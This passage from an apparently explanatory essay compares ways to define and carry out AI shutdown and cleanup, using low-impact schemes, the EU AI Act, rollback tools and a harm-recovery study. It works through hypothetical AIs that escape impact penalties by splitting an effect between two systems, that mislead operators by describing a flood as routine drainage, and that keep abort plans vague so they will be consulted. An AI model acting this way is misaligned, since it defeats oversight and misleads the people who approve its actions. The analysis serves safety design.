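Armstrong and Levinstein's other version exempts a result instead of a message. An AI gives its owners stock-market advice, and they announce that the advice was good if they multiply their fortune by ten within a year. The AI then has to keep the world close to one in which it stayed off, a random tip made the owners just as rich, and they made the same announcement. If the AI picks one stock out of a thousand and the announcement means that this stock beat all the others, a random tip would have led to the announcement one time in a thousand. Armstrong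 and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely an outcome that could have happened by luck.

They warn that the announcement would be a dangerous goal, because an AI told to bring it about could do so without making anyone rich. They think the announcement is safe as a condition, because the standard is a world without the AI, where the owners would announce success only after getting rich.

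The method depends on the lucky world being fairly ordinary. A lucky world with a one in a thousand chance of occurring may be acceptable. But if each of the forty patients independently had a one in ten chance of recovering unaided, the chance that all of them would recover is 1 in 10⁴⁰. A world that improbable might be strange in other ways too, so resembling it would be little reassurance.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose splitting a large effect between two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs two coordinates to hit it. Each AI supplies one coordinate and considers only the impact it would have if the other AI were off. The laser would then miss, so each AI can supply a correct coordinate and still count as having low impact. The scheme fails if either AI can see that the other is on. An outcome-based definition of shutdown would probably make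 it fail, because an AI that checked the state of the world after the signal would notice that the asteroid was gone.

### Asking the operators

People can also approve effects one by one. In *low impact*, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI in normal use might need permission for only a few good consequences, such as cured patients noticing that they feel better and a larger population using more resources, and would minimise all other effects. It could show the operators the largest effects that nobody has approved in advance and ask whether to allow them. A single general permission covers logs.

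The order of the questions matters. At the signal, the clinic AI's effects are 40 units for the patients, 8 for the heat and 0.5 for the leak, so operators who look only at the two largest never hear about the leak. If the AI ranks the effects by their predicted size on day 10, the leak comes first at 512. The operators then depend on forecasts and have to trust whoever makes them.

An AI that scores better when people approve its effects also has a reason to influence those people. Yudkowsky expects it to favour effects that the programmers would permit by mistake, and perhaps to change what they permit. The clinic AI could describe a flooded basement as routine drainage. Operators would reduce this risk by asking their questions after the AI had halted and using another tool to find the answers.

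### Halting first and cleaning up afterwards

The remaining repair is to drop the comparison of worlds from the definition of shutdown. The system halts in the process-based sense, and people then decide what to clean up. Product recalls work roughly like this. When a carmaker finds that a model's brakes are faulty, it tells owners to stop driving and then arranges repairs or refunds, without trying to put them where they would be if they had never bought the car.

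The European Union's AI Act follows a similar order. A provider that knows or suspects that its high-risk system breaks the rules must act immediately, for example by withdrawing, disabling or recalling it, as the European Commission's *Article 20* explains. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes immediately, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*. These duties fall on a company, and the corrective actions apply to the system itself. Switching the system off satisfies the duty to disable it even if a valve is still open somewhere. The duties begin on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the duty to keep logs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

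Recent work on getting agents to accept shutdown covers the halt but mostly leaves out the cleanup. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert any goal into one under which an agent shuts down on request and neither prevents nor causes the request. In Nayebi's model, the state never changes after shutdown, so a leak cannot grow. Carey and Everitt are an exception, since they require that shutdown not leave the human worse off. To meet that requirement, a hospital would have to move patients off any ventilator the AI controls before halting the AI.

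Engineers have built tools for the cleanup. The recovery manager in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) sits outside the agent and logs its completed actions. When an action fails, the manager retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks the language model for an alternative. If that fails too, the manager undoes the completed actions, beginning with those that depend on others. If an agent had opened an account with a supplier and ordered a pump through it, the manager would cancel the order before closing the account. The manager then reports to the agent, which can make a new plan. After a shutdown signal, the manager could report to people instead.

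Such tools need an opposite for every action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes rollback one of six basic ways for an operator's software to intervene, with rollback executing the opposite actions "if available". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that records a compensating action for each change it makes on a remote service. The paper lists as an assumption that these actions exist and succeed. That is a strong assumption because software can always rewind an agent's own context but, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes, can undo only some of the agent's changes to the outside world.

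People also disagree about what a good cleanup is. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgements in which people chose between two plans for repairing harm that an agent had done. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of real differences in values. A definition that requires the closest possible match with a baseline requires about the most thorough cleanup possible, which many people might not choose even for effects they dislike.

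They then gave agents 50 recovery tasks on a simulated desktop. In one, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of employees' private details in a public channel. It deleted the message, checked who still had access, posted the file in the right channel and told the people concerned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, did better when a small model trained on the human judgements chose among ten draft plans. They estimated that people would prefer the result to Sonnet's unaided work 67% of the time. They assumed that someone had already noticed the harm.

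### When only the stopped system knows

A serious objection to halting first is that no one else may have the information needed to undo the system's work. The clinic AI can identify the valve it opened. If the returning managers need four days to find that valve, the leak grows from 0.5 units to 8. The problem is far worse with replicating machines, because people who have never seen the design would have to work out how to stop them while they multiplied.

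Abort plans prepared in advance are the best answer to this. Before the AI opens a valve, for example, it records where the valve is and how to close it. Replicating machines spread too fast for operators to stop them by following written instructions, so the machines would still need to stop by themselves when they lose the AI's signal.

The preparation has to begin with the first action because, as *Always-On Agents* points out, nobody can reverse effects that the system didn't record at the time. People also need to read the plan before they rely on it. *POLAR* criticises earlier recovery systems because people could check how a system undid its actions only after it had done so. It proposes working out the sequence of recovery steps beforehand from a structured description of the tools.

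Even a complete plan can go out of date, for example if the AI planned to reopen a ward it had closed and the hospital has since filled the ward with equipment. The operators could restart the AI only to ask it questions, without access to anything it could change. But it would then be running again, and they would have no easy way to check its answers. An AI that expects to be consulted may also benefit from keeping its plans vague. Carey and Everitt's requirement gives designers a reason to forbid vague plans, because an AI that holds the only instructions for a dangerous valve has made its own shutdown harmful.

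If the operators hand the cleanup to a second AI, they should give it specific jobs, such as "close valve 14". If they asked it to make the town as similar as possible to what it would have been without the first AI, it would have the same incentive as the first AI to kill the patients.

The table shows how the repairs apply to four cases, assuming that the AI tries to meet the definition wherever the definition compares worlds, that it can stop the machines, and that nobody wants them to keep running.

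| Repair | Saved patients | Leaking valve | Self-replicating machines | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay while the task stays done | live, if the pay exceeds the penalty | AI closes it | AI stops them, unless its pay depends on them | at risk |
| Restart the baseline at each reward | live | AI closes it if it opened it after the last reward | AI stops them if it released them after the last reward | latest entries at risk |
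| Future inaction baseline with a list | live | AI closes it if it is on the list | AI stops them if they are on the list | safe |
| Exempt chosen effects | live, if exempt | AI closes it | AI stops them, unless an exemption covers them | safe, if exempt |
| Halt first, then clean up | live | people close it once they find it | probably too late, unless the machines stop themselves | safe |
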